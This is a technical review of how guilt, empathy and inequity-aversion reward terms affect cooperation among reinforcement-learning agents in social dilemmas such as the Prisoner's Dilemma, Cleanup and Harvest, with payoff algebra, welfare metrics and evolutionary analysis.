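# Guilt, empathy and inequity-aversion rewards for cooperation among learning agents

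## Social dilemmas, learning agents and social reward terms

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, or fears cooperating alone, although all of them do better if all cooperate. Shared fisheries and irrigation systems are common examples. Artificial agents that learn by trial and error, each for its own reward, face the same problem when they train together. One line of research tries to solve it by adding a term to the reward, usually modelled on a human motive such as envy, guilt or empathy, and then checking whether cooperation appears and lasts. Many of these terms come from economics and psychology, where they helped explain why people cooperate more than they would out of self-interest alone.

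### Greed and fear

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. By convention these payoffs have letters: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, T (temptation) for the lone defector and S (sucker) for the lone cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game as a social dilemma when four things hold:

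- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector;
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The last condition covers two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are differences between payoffs, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly excludes any reference to feelings. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt, where two hunters can only bring down the stag together, has only fear. A player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than by defecting. Chicken has only greed, because each player would like to exploit the other, but mutual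 defection is the worst outcome.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, the other defects |

"Stable" here means a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises and neither gains by changing only their own choice. The difference between the games matters because a reward term that removes the gain from exploiting a cooperator may have no effect on a player who defects only out of fear of being exploited.

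### What selfish learners do

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without telling it which actions are right. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns.

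When several agents learn at once, each agent's best policy changes as the others change theirs. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls this the moving-target problem. The simplest approach is to ignore the problem and use "independent" learners, which treat one another as part of the environment.

When two such learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma above and the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Defecting always earns 1 + *q* more, so experience pushes each agent towards defection, and the advantage grows as the partner cooperates more. If both cooperate with the same probability *p*, each earns 1 + 3*p* − *p*² on average, which is 3 when both always cooperate, 2.25 when *p* is one half and 1 when neither ever cooperates. Each agent therefore gains by defecting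 more, given what the other is doing, but both are worse off when both do so.

Repetition complicates this, since a partner who remembers the last round can respond to defection by defecting. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of selfish learners whose moves could depend on the previous round. Each learner adopted a small random change to its strategy whenever the change raised its own payoff. Cooperating lowered a learner's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2. Of 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection. Pairs that began by always defecting continued to defect.

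Learners have a strong but not universal tendency to drift toward defection, and this drift depends on details of the learner unrelated to its motives. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), differences in learning rate alone can determine whether a population of selfish learners reaches unconditional defection or nearly optimal cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes learners that sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but fall back into defection when they ignore past experience or become short-sighted. Showing that a social reward term produces cooperation therefore requires a selfish baseline with the same learning settings.

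### Dilemmas that take many steps

Cooperating is a single move in a matrix game, but looking after a fishery takes many. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, which is played over many steps and in which cooperating and defecting are learned policies. To check whether a game qualifies, a researcher picks one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, plays them against each other, and writes the average long-run returns into a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies the four conditions above. Sorting the policies takes some judgement, because cooperativeness comes in degrees and the researcher has to draw the line, for instance by how often a policy attacks the other player.

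For more than two players the table becomes unwieldy. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with two curves. Let $R_c(\ell)$ be the average return of the cooperators when $\ell$ of the $N$ players cooperate, and $R_d(\ell)$ that of the defectors. The conditions are then:

1. $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$: everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
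2. $R_c(N) > R_c(1)$: everyone cooperating beats being the only cooperator.
3. $R_d(\ell) > R_c(\ell+1)$ when few others cooperate (fear), or when many do (greed), or both.

(Hughes and colleagues write $R_c(0)$ in the second condition, but the average return to cooperators is undefined when there are none. The third condition also needs the shifted index used in their diagram.) The conditions no longer require that cooperation beat taking turns.

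A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots $R_c(\ell+1)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ against $\ell$, the number of *other* players who cooperate. For each $\ell$, the two curves show the remaining player's return from cooperating and from defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperator's curve rises from 0 to 3 and the defector's from 1 to 5. The gap between the curves represents fear at the left end and greed at the right end. The dilemma is visible because the cooperator's curve ends higher than the defector's curve begins.

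Drawing the diagram for a complicated game requires policies that reliably cooperate or defect. Hughes and colleagues got them by altering the game, for example by removing some agents' ability to do the cooperative work. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) instead prompts copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna, to play a cooperating or defecting role. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) still uses the definition's 2018 conditions and the same diagrams to check a suite of newer environments.

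### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games from Hughes and colleagues recur throughout this literature. In both, five agents move around a grid. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river elsewhere. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, until at a high enough level none grow. Every episode starts just past that level, so an agent has to leave the field and clean the river before any agent can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, so an agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean. If all agents do that, they all get zero reward.

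Cooperation in Harvest requires only restraint in eating apples. An apple regrows faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. Its chance of regrowing at each step is 0.05 with three or more apples within a distance of two, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. A patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by eating the next apple now, but the whole group bears the loss of regrowth.

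Agents in both games also carry a fining beam. A hit deducts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from that of its target, while a miss deducts nothing. Each fine therefore removes 51 apples' worth of reward from the group, so punishment is a very inefficient way to protect apples unless the threat alone is enough. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses the same two deductions in Harvest. Other versions differ, so returns are not directly comparable across papers.

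*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies selfish learners in an earlier form of Harvest, where the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps and imposes no fine. For roughly the first 900 training episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting, and the stock collapsed in every episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they had moved at random. A single agent training alone did learn to harvest sustainably, so the difficulty lay in sharing the resource. The group's returns recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents learned to knock each other out of play, which left fewer of them harvesting at a time. Higher group returns are therefore not enough to show that agents are cooperating.

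### Adding a social term

The reward an agent receives from the environment, before anyone adds anything, is its game reward. The social term is an added part that depends on how others fare or on how the agent has treated them. The sum of the two is the subjective reward, and this is what the agent learns to maximise:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t + F_i^t$$

with $r$ for the game reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, $F$ for the social term and $u$ for the subjective reward. Researchers judge the outcome by game rewards, since an agent could raise its subjective reward without anyone eating one more apple.

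In multi-step games, agents collect rewards at different times, so the rewards from a single step are a poor measure of who is doing well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare reward traces, which are running sums that give older rewards less weight. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that most social reward terms of this kind need the other agents' rewards as an input, which are available in a simulator but mostly not in the real world.

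The most common social reward terms are inequity aversion and empathic weighting. Inequity aversion penalises differences between an agent's rewards and those of others. It weights aversion to being behind (alpha), often called envy, separately from aversion to being ahead (beta), often called guilt. Empathic weighting adds *w* times the others' rewards to the agent's own.

Unfortunately, "guilt" also has two other meanings in this field. Expectation-based guilt (weight theta) is a penalty for giving another player less than the agent believes that player expected. Guilt after defection is a cost that an agent bears because it has itself defected, whatever the other player expected or earned. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, and one case of mere luck from Harvest, the three come apart quickly:

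| What happens | Aversion to being ahead | Expectation-based guilt | Guilt after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defects on a cooperator who expected 3 | 5 × beta | 3 × theta | cost applies |
| Both defect, and the partner expected 1 | none | none | cost applies |
| Both defect, and the partner had hoped to exploit the agent and expected 5 | none | 4 × theta | cost applies |
| Both show restraint in Harvest, and the agent happens to find two more apples | 2 × beta | none, if the partner got what it expected | none |

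The third row is a little odd because the agent is penalised for disappointing a would-be exploiter. The fourth is more troublesome in practice, because aversion to being ahead penalises an agent for good luck as readily as for free-riding. The terms also need different information. The first term needs everyone's rewards, the second needs a model of what others believe, and the third needs a way to recognise defection, which is easy in a matrix game but hard in a game where defecting is a policy rather than a single action. A result about "guilty agents" under one meaning does not carry over to the others.

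### How to tell whether a group did well

Collective return is the sum of all agents' game rewards over an episode. (Some papers divide it by the episode's length, which leaves the ranking alone when episodes are equally long.) Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is now the return of agent $i$. It equals 1 when all returns are the same. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards, so that a group which strips the field early scores low. Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the returns, low when any agent is left with little. Mohamed and colleagues compute it as $\exp(\text{mean of } \log(1 + R_i)) - 1$, and shift the returns first in one game (the logarithm fails for a return of −1 or below).

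Consider three invented outcomes of a five-player game:

| Returns | Collective return | Equality | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 300 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 250 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 1.0 | 10 |

Collective return ranks the first outcome highest, while Nash welfare ranks the second highest. Equality gives the second and third outcomes the same score. It also ranks shared poverty above the first outcome, whereas Nash welfare ranks shared poverty below the first.

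The first row is close to what happens in Cleanup. In *D3C* (2020), agents trained directly on the group's total always ended up with three eating and two cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues likewise find that their most productive configurations often leave one agent with almost nothing.

Rewarding equality can also encourage defection when the agents' circumstances differ. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in years of prison, where the second prisoner serves five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, the payoffs are −1 for the first prisoner and −6 for the second. If only the second defects, they are −3 and −5. Defecting narrows the gap from five years to two, so a reward term that penalises raw differences pushes the second prisoner towards it.

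### What each kind of evidence can establish

Algebra on a matrix game can show exactly which weights make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but not whether a learner that starts from random play will reach it, or which equilibrium the learner will reach when there are two. Evolutionary models address whether a disposition to guilt, or to concern for others, would persist in a population where successful dispositions spread. Their results can depend on modelling choices that look minor. For example, McAvoy and colleagues found that evolution favours selfish learning when learning rules change about as fast as strategies, but that other rules routinely invade it when learning rules change more slowly.

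A training experiment shows that a particular learner, with particular weights, found a cooperative policy in a particular game. The learner's partners are normally the agents it trained with, and the group may have become used to one another, so a high collective return in training is weak evidence of how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent is exploitable if a selfish partner gains by defecting while the agent goes on cooperating, and testing for this requires a selfish partner. Melting Pot, an older benchmark that Guo and colleagues built on, provides a more general test by pairing agents with partners that were not present in training.

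Only experiments with human participants can show how people respond to such agents, and people may retaliate, forgive or lose interest in ways that no simulated partner does. Language models have already learned habits from human text before any such training, so their cooperation afterwards is evidence that the social term helped only if the same model cooperates less when trained on the game reward alone.

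## What the terms do to a one-shot game

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to show exactly what each social term does. Each term replaces the game rewards 5, 3, 1 and 0 with subjective rewards, which determine the better reply to each move the partner could make. When greed and fear are recomputed from the subjective rewards, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if greed is negative, and to a defector if fear is negative. If both are negative, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does.

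### Inequity aversion

The standard formula comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted one model to cover both the experiments in which people share and those in which they behave selfishly. For $n$ players with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, player $i$ maximises

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

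Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than alpha, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. A player with beta at 0.5 who is ahead of one other player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. With beta at 1, the player would throw a dollar away just to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible. They set no upper limit on alpha. A player with alpha at 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a better-off player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

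In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives:

| Agent's move, partner's move | Game reward | Gap | Subjective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | none | 3 |
| defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 ahead | 5 − 5 × beta |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 behind | −5 × alpha |
| defect, defect | 1 | none | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − 5 × beta, which means beta > 0.4. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns −5 × alpha, so defecting is better for every alpha the model allows. When beta is above 0.4, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and the term has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. It also raises fear from 1 to 1 + 5 × alpha.

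How sure of the partner does such an agent have to be? If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating is better when

$$3q - 5\alpha(1-q) > (5 - 5\beta)q + (1-q).$$

Collecting the terms in $q$ gives, for beta above 0.4,

$$q > \frac{1 + 5\alpha}{5\alpha + 5\beta - 1}.$$

With both weights at 0.6 the agent needs more than 80% confidence. Within Fehr and Schmidt's limits the requirement never drops to two thirds, because the most favourable case has both weights just under 1. So if two learners start by choosing at random, defecting is the better reply for each of them at the outset, whichever permitted weights they have. Dropping the aversion to being behind changes this. With alpha at zero the requirement is 1/(5 × beta − 1), which is below one half once beta exceeds 0.6. (Alpha at zero breaks the assumption that alpha is at least as large as beta, but that assumption describes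 people, and a designer of agents can ignore it.)

Cooperation breaks down more easily in larger groups. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a public good game in which each unit a player contributes returns *a* units to every player, with *a* below 1 but above 1/*n*. A contributor loses 1 − *a* on each unit and gains at most beta from reduced inequality, so a player with *a* + beta < 1 never contributes. If the number of such players exceeds *a*(*n* − 1)/2, nobody contributes in equilibrium, however much the others dislike being ahead. With four players and *a* at 0.4, the limit is 0.6, so one such player is enough to end all contributions. In the experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round, which fits this prediction reasonably well.

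Aversion to being behind (alpha) makes cooperating alone unattractive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can support cooperation when players can punish each other, as in a game with a fining beam. Suppose players can pay *c* to remove one unit from someone else. One player with *a* + beta of at least 1 can then hold a group of otherwise selfish players to full contributions, provided that *c* is below alpha/((*n* − 1)(1 + alpha)). With four players and alpha at 1, *c* must be below one sixth. The threat is credible because a player who hates being behind will pay to reduce a free rider's payoff. In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 80% of subjects contributed everything in the last round when they could punish.

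### Empathic weighting

The weighted sum is simpler. Each agent maximises

$$u_i = r_i + w\sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

which in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives 3 + 3*w* for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 5*w* for cooperating with a defector and 1 + *w* for mutual defection.

Against a defector, cooperating is better when 5*w* > 1 + *w*, that is, when *w* > 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 + 3*w* > 5, that is, when *w* > 2/3. Cooperation is therefore dominant when *w* is above 2/3, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

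As *w* rises, fear disappears at 1/4 and greed at 2/3. Between these thresholds the game is Chicken, so moderate empathy has a different effect from strong empathy, not just a weaker one. At *w* = 0.5, an agent earns a subjective 5 by defecting on a cooperator, against 4.5 for cooperating, and 2.5 by cooperating with a defector, against 1.5 for defecting. It therefore defects on partners that cooperate and cooperates with partners that defect, which is roughly the opposite of the desired behavior.

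The same calculation for the Stag Hunt and Chicken payoffs given earlier shows how differently the two terms work:

| Game | Greed with inequity aversion | Fear with inequity aversion | Greed with empathic weighting | Fear with empathic weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 − 5 × beta | 1 + 5 × alpha | 2 − 3*w* | 1 − 4*w* |
| Stag Hunt | −1 − 3 × beta | 1 + 3 × alpha | −1 − 4*w* | 1 − 2*w* |
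| Chicken | 1 − 3 × beta | −1 + 3 × alpha | 1 − 2*w* | −1 − 4*w* |

Inequity aversion reduces greed and adds to fear in all of these games, whereas empathic weighting reduces both. In the Stag Hunt, where fear is the only obstacle to cooperation, inequity aversion does not help, and alpha makes the problem worse. In Chicken, inequity aversion can make mutual defection an equilibrium, which it never is for selfish players. This happens once alpha exceeds 1/3, because giving way to a defector then leaves a player too far behind.

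### Expectation-based guilt

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, give expectation-based guilt its formula. Let $m_j$ be the payoff that player $j$ ends up with and $E_j$ the payoff that $j$ expected before play began, given $j$'s own plan and beliefs about the others. The shortfall is

$$D_j = \max(0, E_j - m_j).$$

Player $i$ answers only for the part it could have prevented, so they subtract the smallest shortfall that $i$ could have brought about by choosing differently. With $G_{ij}$ for what is left, player $i$ maximises the expected value of

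$$u_i = m_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\theta_{ij} G_{ij}.$$

They point out that $D_j$ gives the same best replies as $G_{ij}$, and it is easier to calculate with. They define a second kind of guilt, which depends on how much the other player blames $i$, but in a two-player game with simultaneous moves both kinds give the same equilibria in which nobody randomises.

Suppose the agent believes that its partner expects a payoff of *e*. A partner that plans to cooperate will get 0 or 3, so it can expect at most 3. A partner that plans to defect will get 1 or 5, so it expects at least 1.

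Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and does not disappoint the partner. Defecting leaves the partner with 0 and earns 5 − theta × *e*, so cooperating is better when theta > 2/*e*.

Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and again does not disappoint the partner, who gets 5. Defecting leaves the partner with 1 and earns 1 − theta × (*e* − 1). Cooperating is better when theta > 1/(*e* − 1), but when *e* is 1, defecting is better whatever theta is.

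| Expectation the agent attributes to its partner | Theta needed against a cooperator | Theta needed against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 2 | no theta is enough |
| 2 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 3 | above 2/3 | above 1/2 |
| 5 | cannot arise | above 1/4 |

With an expectation of 3, a guilt-averse agent cooperates against either move if theta is above 2/3. With an expectation of 1, it cooperates against a cooperator only if theta exceeds 2, and it defects against a defector whatever theta is. The agent's behavior therefore depends on the expectation as well as the weight theta.

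Battigalli and Dufwenberg require beliefs to be correct in equilibrium, and several outcomes can meet this condition. If both players defect and both foresee it, each expects 1 and gets 1, so nobody is let down and neither has a reason to change. They prove that in simultaneous games without chance moves, every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium at any theta. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium once theta exceeds 2/3, because each player expects 3 and would be let down if the other defected.

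One-sided exploitation can also be stable. Suppose one player always cooperates, the other always defects, and both know it. The defector expects 5, so the cooperator would let the defector down by 4 by switching to defection, and keeps cooperating if theta exceeds 1/4. The cooperator expects 0 and gets 0, so the defector has nothing to feel guilty about. With theta above 2/3 for both players, all four combinations of moves are equilibria. This follows from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's general result that enough guilt can support any outcome if every alternative leaves somebody worse off than in that outcome. Exploitation meets that condition because every alternative leaves the exploiter worse off.

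Guilt can rule out the selfish outcome when players move in sequence. In one of their examples, Ann can stop the game and leave Bob with 2, which is what he expects her to do. If both continue instead, Ann can either share or grab everything, and grabbing would leave Bob 2 short of what he had expected. When her theta exceeds 3/2, she shares. Bob can foresee this and continues, so Ann does better by continuing too, and the selfish outcome is no longer an equilibrium. In the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player sees the other's move before choosing.

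### Who keeps cooperating with a defector

The calculations above fix how each kind of agent replies to a move it can predict:

| Agent | Reply to a known cooperator | Reply to a known defector |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, beta above 0.4 | cooperates | defects |
| Empathic weighting, *w* below 1/4 | defects | defects |
| Empathic weighting, *w* between 1/4 and 2/3 | defects | cooperates |
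| Empathic weighting, *w* above 2/3 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Theta of 1, partner believed to expect 3 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Theta of 1, partner believed to expect 1 | defects | defects |

The inequity-averse agent is the only one of these agents that matches its partner's move in both cases. It can still lose a round by wrongly expecting cooperation, but it stops cooperating once it learns that its partner defects. However, two such agents can remain stuck in mutual defection.

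An empathic agent with *w* above 2/3 escapes that trap and is exploitable for the same reason. A selfish partner gets 5 from it by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Nothing in the weighted sum distinguishes a reward that the partner earned by cooperating from one that it took by defecting, and the agent counts both towards its own subjective reward. No value of *w* avoids the difficulty in this game: every weight large enough to make the agent cooperate with a cooperator also makes it cooperate with a defector. (A fixed cost on one's own defections behaves similarly. Above 2 it makes cooperation dominant, with no regard to what the partner does.)

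The guilt-averse agent cooperates with a defector, and so is exploited, when it believes the defector expected more than 1 + 1/theta, which is 2 when theta is 1. At that theta, a partner that openly expects mutual defection gets 1, but if it could convince the agent that it had expected 3, it could defect and get 5. A partner that can influence the agent's estimate therefore gains by seeming to expect a lot. The more sensitive the agent is to guilt, the less the partner has to exaggerate. When theta is 4, an apparent expectation just above 1.25 is enough. Anyone building such an agent needs to know where its estimate of the partner's expectations comes from and whether the partner can manipulate it.

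### How much reward players need to exchange

The threshold for *w* has a counterpart in which no agent needs a social motive at all. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, let players sign a binding contract before the game. Each keeps a share $s$ of its own future reward and divides the rest equally among the other players, so that player $i$ ends up with

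$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

A game's symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation still becomes dominant. When the level is high, players need to share only a little.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5*s* by defecting, so *s* must be below 3/5. A player facing a defector gets 5(1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so *s* must be below 4/5. The first condition is the stricter one. Players can keep up to 3/5 of their rewards and must exchange at least 2/5. (At exactly 3/5 a player facing a cooperator is indifferent, so strictly the level is a limit.)

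Dividing the two-player formula by *s* leaves each player's preferences unchanged and gives the weighted sum, with *w* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. Setting *s* to 3/5 gives *w* = 2/3, and setting it to 4/5 gives *w* = 1/4, which are the thresholds found above. Willis and colleagues report a level of 2/3 for both Chicken and the Stag Hunt, with the same payoffs as in the table above. This corresponds to *w* = 1/2, which also agrees with the thresholds for those games.

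The contract and empathy create the same incentives, but only the contract compensates a cooperator whose partner defects. Under the contract, at a share of 3/5, the defector ends up with 3, which is no more than it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator receives 2. An empathic agent in the cooperator's position has a game reward of 0, and its partner keeps the whole 5. Willis and colleagues also object that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt added rewards of any kind. Their own method needs enforceable agreements and a currency that every player values equally. Even then, a player in Chicken who is confident that the other will give way has no reason to sign.

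Players in larger groups can keep less of their own reward under the exchange, but they don't have to put more weight on each other player's reward. Willis and colleagues extend a Prisoner's Dilemma to *n* players by letting each cooperator give up *d* and benefit the others by *c* in total, spread evenly. The symmetrical level is then *c*/(*c* + *d*(*n* − 1)). With *c* at 3 and *d* at 1, players can keep 3/4 of their reward in a group of two, 3/7 in a group of five and 1/4 in a group of ten. The weight they must put on each other player's reward, relative to their own, is *d*/*c*, or 1/3, at every group size. The share they keep falls because they must give that weight to more players.

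Sharing with everyone can also give away more reward than necessary. If players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits a single neighbour, each needs to share only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, and can keep 3/4 of its reward however large the circle is. With equal sharing in a three-player circle, each would keep 3/5. Willis and colleagues compute the best sharing pattern with a linear program, but the time this takes roughly triples with each extra player and reached 86 seconds at 17 players.

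Equal exchange fails in a different way when the group does best if only some players cooperate, as in Cleanup. In a three-player example from Willis and colleagues, total reward is highest when exactly two cooperate. If every player keeps 3/5 of its own reward, all three such outcomes are equilibria, but equal exchange cannot determine which player defects because it treats them all alike. A single *w* shared by every agent has the same limitation. An unequal contract can determine who defects, but it leaves each player only 3/11 of its own reward.

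### Why potential-based shaping leaves the dilemma in place

Reinforcement learning has a well-known way of adding rewards that does not alter what an agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay the agent for moving between states:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which rewards lose value with each step. Over an episode of $K$ steps the payments cancel in a chain:

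$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^K\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend this to games with several players. Potential-based terms leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. They show that any other form of added state-to-state reward may change the equilibria of some game.

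A one-shot game starts in one state and ends after one pair of moves, so a potential-based term adds the same constant to every cell of the table and leaves the better reply unchanged. A bonus that depended only on the partner's move would also leave it unchanged. The empathic term can change the better reply because it varies with the agent's own move, adding 3*w* when the agent cooperates with a cooperator and nothing when it defects on one. Papers sometimes blur this distinction by using "reward shaping" for any added reward. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes its guilt term as reward shaping but notes that the term is defined over actions, whereas earlier work defined shaping over states.

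Suppose a designer sets the potential in Cleanup to the cleanliness of the river. An agent that cleans gets an immediate reward, which may help it discover that cleaning matters. It loses this bonus as waste returns, or at the latest when the episode ends, so free-riding is exactly as advantageous as before. *ARMS* (2026) states more generally that the equilibria stay the same if the new rewards preserve each agent's ranking of possible histories against every fixed set of partners. A social term therefore has to change at least one of these rankings to remove a dilemma.

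Methods that protect the original optimum would therefore defeat the purpose here. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes one method that converts other added rewards into potential-based form and another that shrinks the added reward to zero during training. Converting a guilt term would remove its effect on the equilibria. Shrinking it to zero would return the agents to the original game, where cooperation could last in a Stag Hunt but would again be a losing move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

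Potential-based shaping can change how agents behave even though it leaves the equilibria unchanged. According to *SAT-MARL* (2020), it can improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the designer's choice of potential. In a game with two equilibria, it could plausibly steer learners to the better one, so it might help with a Stag Hunt even though it cannot help with greed.

### Learning, time and beliefs

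The thresholds don't account for how agents learn. Learning is simplest above *w* = 2/3, where cooperation is dominant. Each agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, so learning pushes both agents towards cooperation. With inequity aversion, the result depends on how often the partner cooperates early in training. With *w* between 1/4 and 2/3, two identical learners may end up in the unequal outcomes of Chicken, and the algebra does not determine which agent will cooperate while the other defects.

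The one-shot analysis leaves out time. In training experiments, inequity-averse agents compare reward traces rather than single payoffs, so the thresholds above do not apply to them. Repetition also does not always give partners a reason to retaliate. Willis and colleagues note that a fixed, known number of rounds leaves the required exchange unchanged for rational players, because the last round is a one-shot game and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

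Beliefs may be the largest gap between the one-shot analysis and learning agents. Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume that players know one another's sensitivity to guilt, an assumption they call "clearly farfetched". A learning agent has to estimate its partner's expectations while the partner is still changing, and the estimate can be wrong for a long time. How an analyst treats beliefs can also change the predicted outcome. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's result, mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt at any theta. Nguyen and colleagues hold the believed expectation fixed and find conditions under which only mutual cooperation remains. Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions, which differ on whether a player who is let down often enough comes to expect less.

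## Evolutionary models of guilt and concern for others

A designer can set an agent's weights to any values derived from the algebra. A disposition that has to compete with others is harder to sustain, because an agent with a social term sometimes gives up game reward to benefit its partner. Evolutionary models test whether such agents survive when success depends only on game reward.

### Hidden and visible preferences

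In what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, each agent chooses the move that maximises its subjective reward, and its game reward then determines how many copies of it the next generation contains. (Copying can mean inheritance or imitation.)

Suppose a share *x* of a large population is empathic, with *w* above 2/3, and the rest are selfish. Pairs meet at random to play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The empathic agents cooperate with everyone and earn 3*x* on average. The selfish agents earn 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*, which is more than 3*x* at every *x*, so the empathic agents die out.

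Visible preferences protect a disposition only if agents who have it treat different partners differently. Agents that cooperate even with a known defector gain nothing from seeing what kind of partner they have. Visibility makes a large difference to inequity-averse agents with beta above 0.4, because they defect on selfish partners and get 1, but can cooperate with each other and get 3 if they settle on the better of their two equilibria. Their average payoff is then 1 + 2*x*, where *x* is their share of the population, while selfish agents get 1 from everybody.

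The economists Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a general result that when agents cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the game rewards. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

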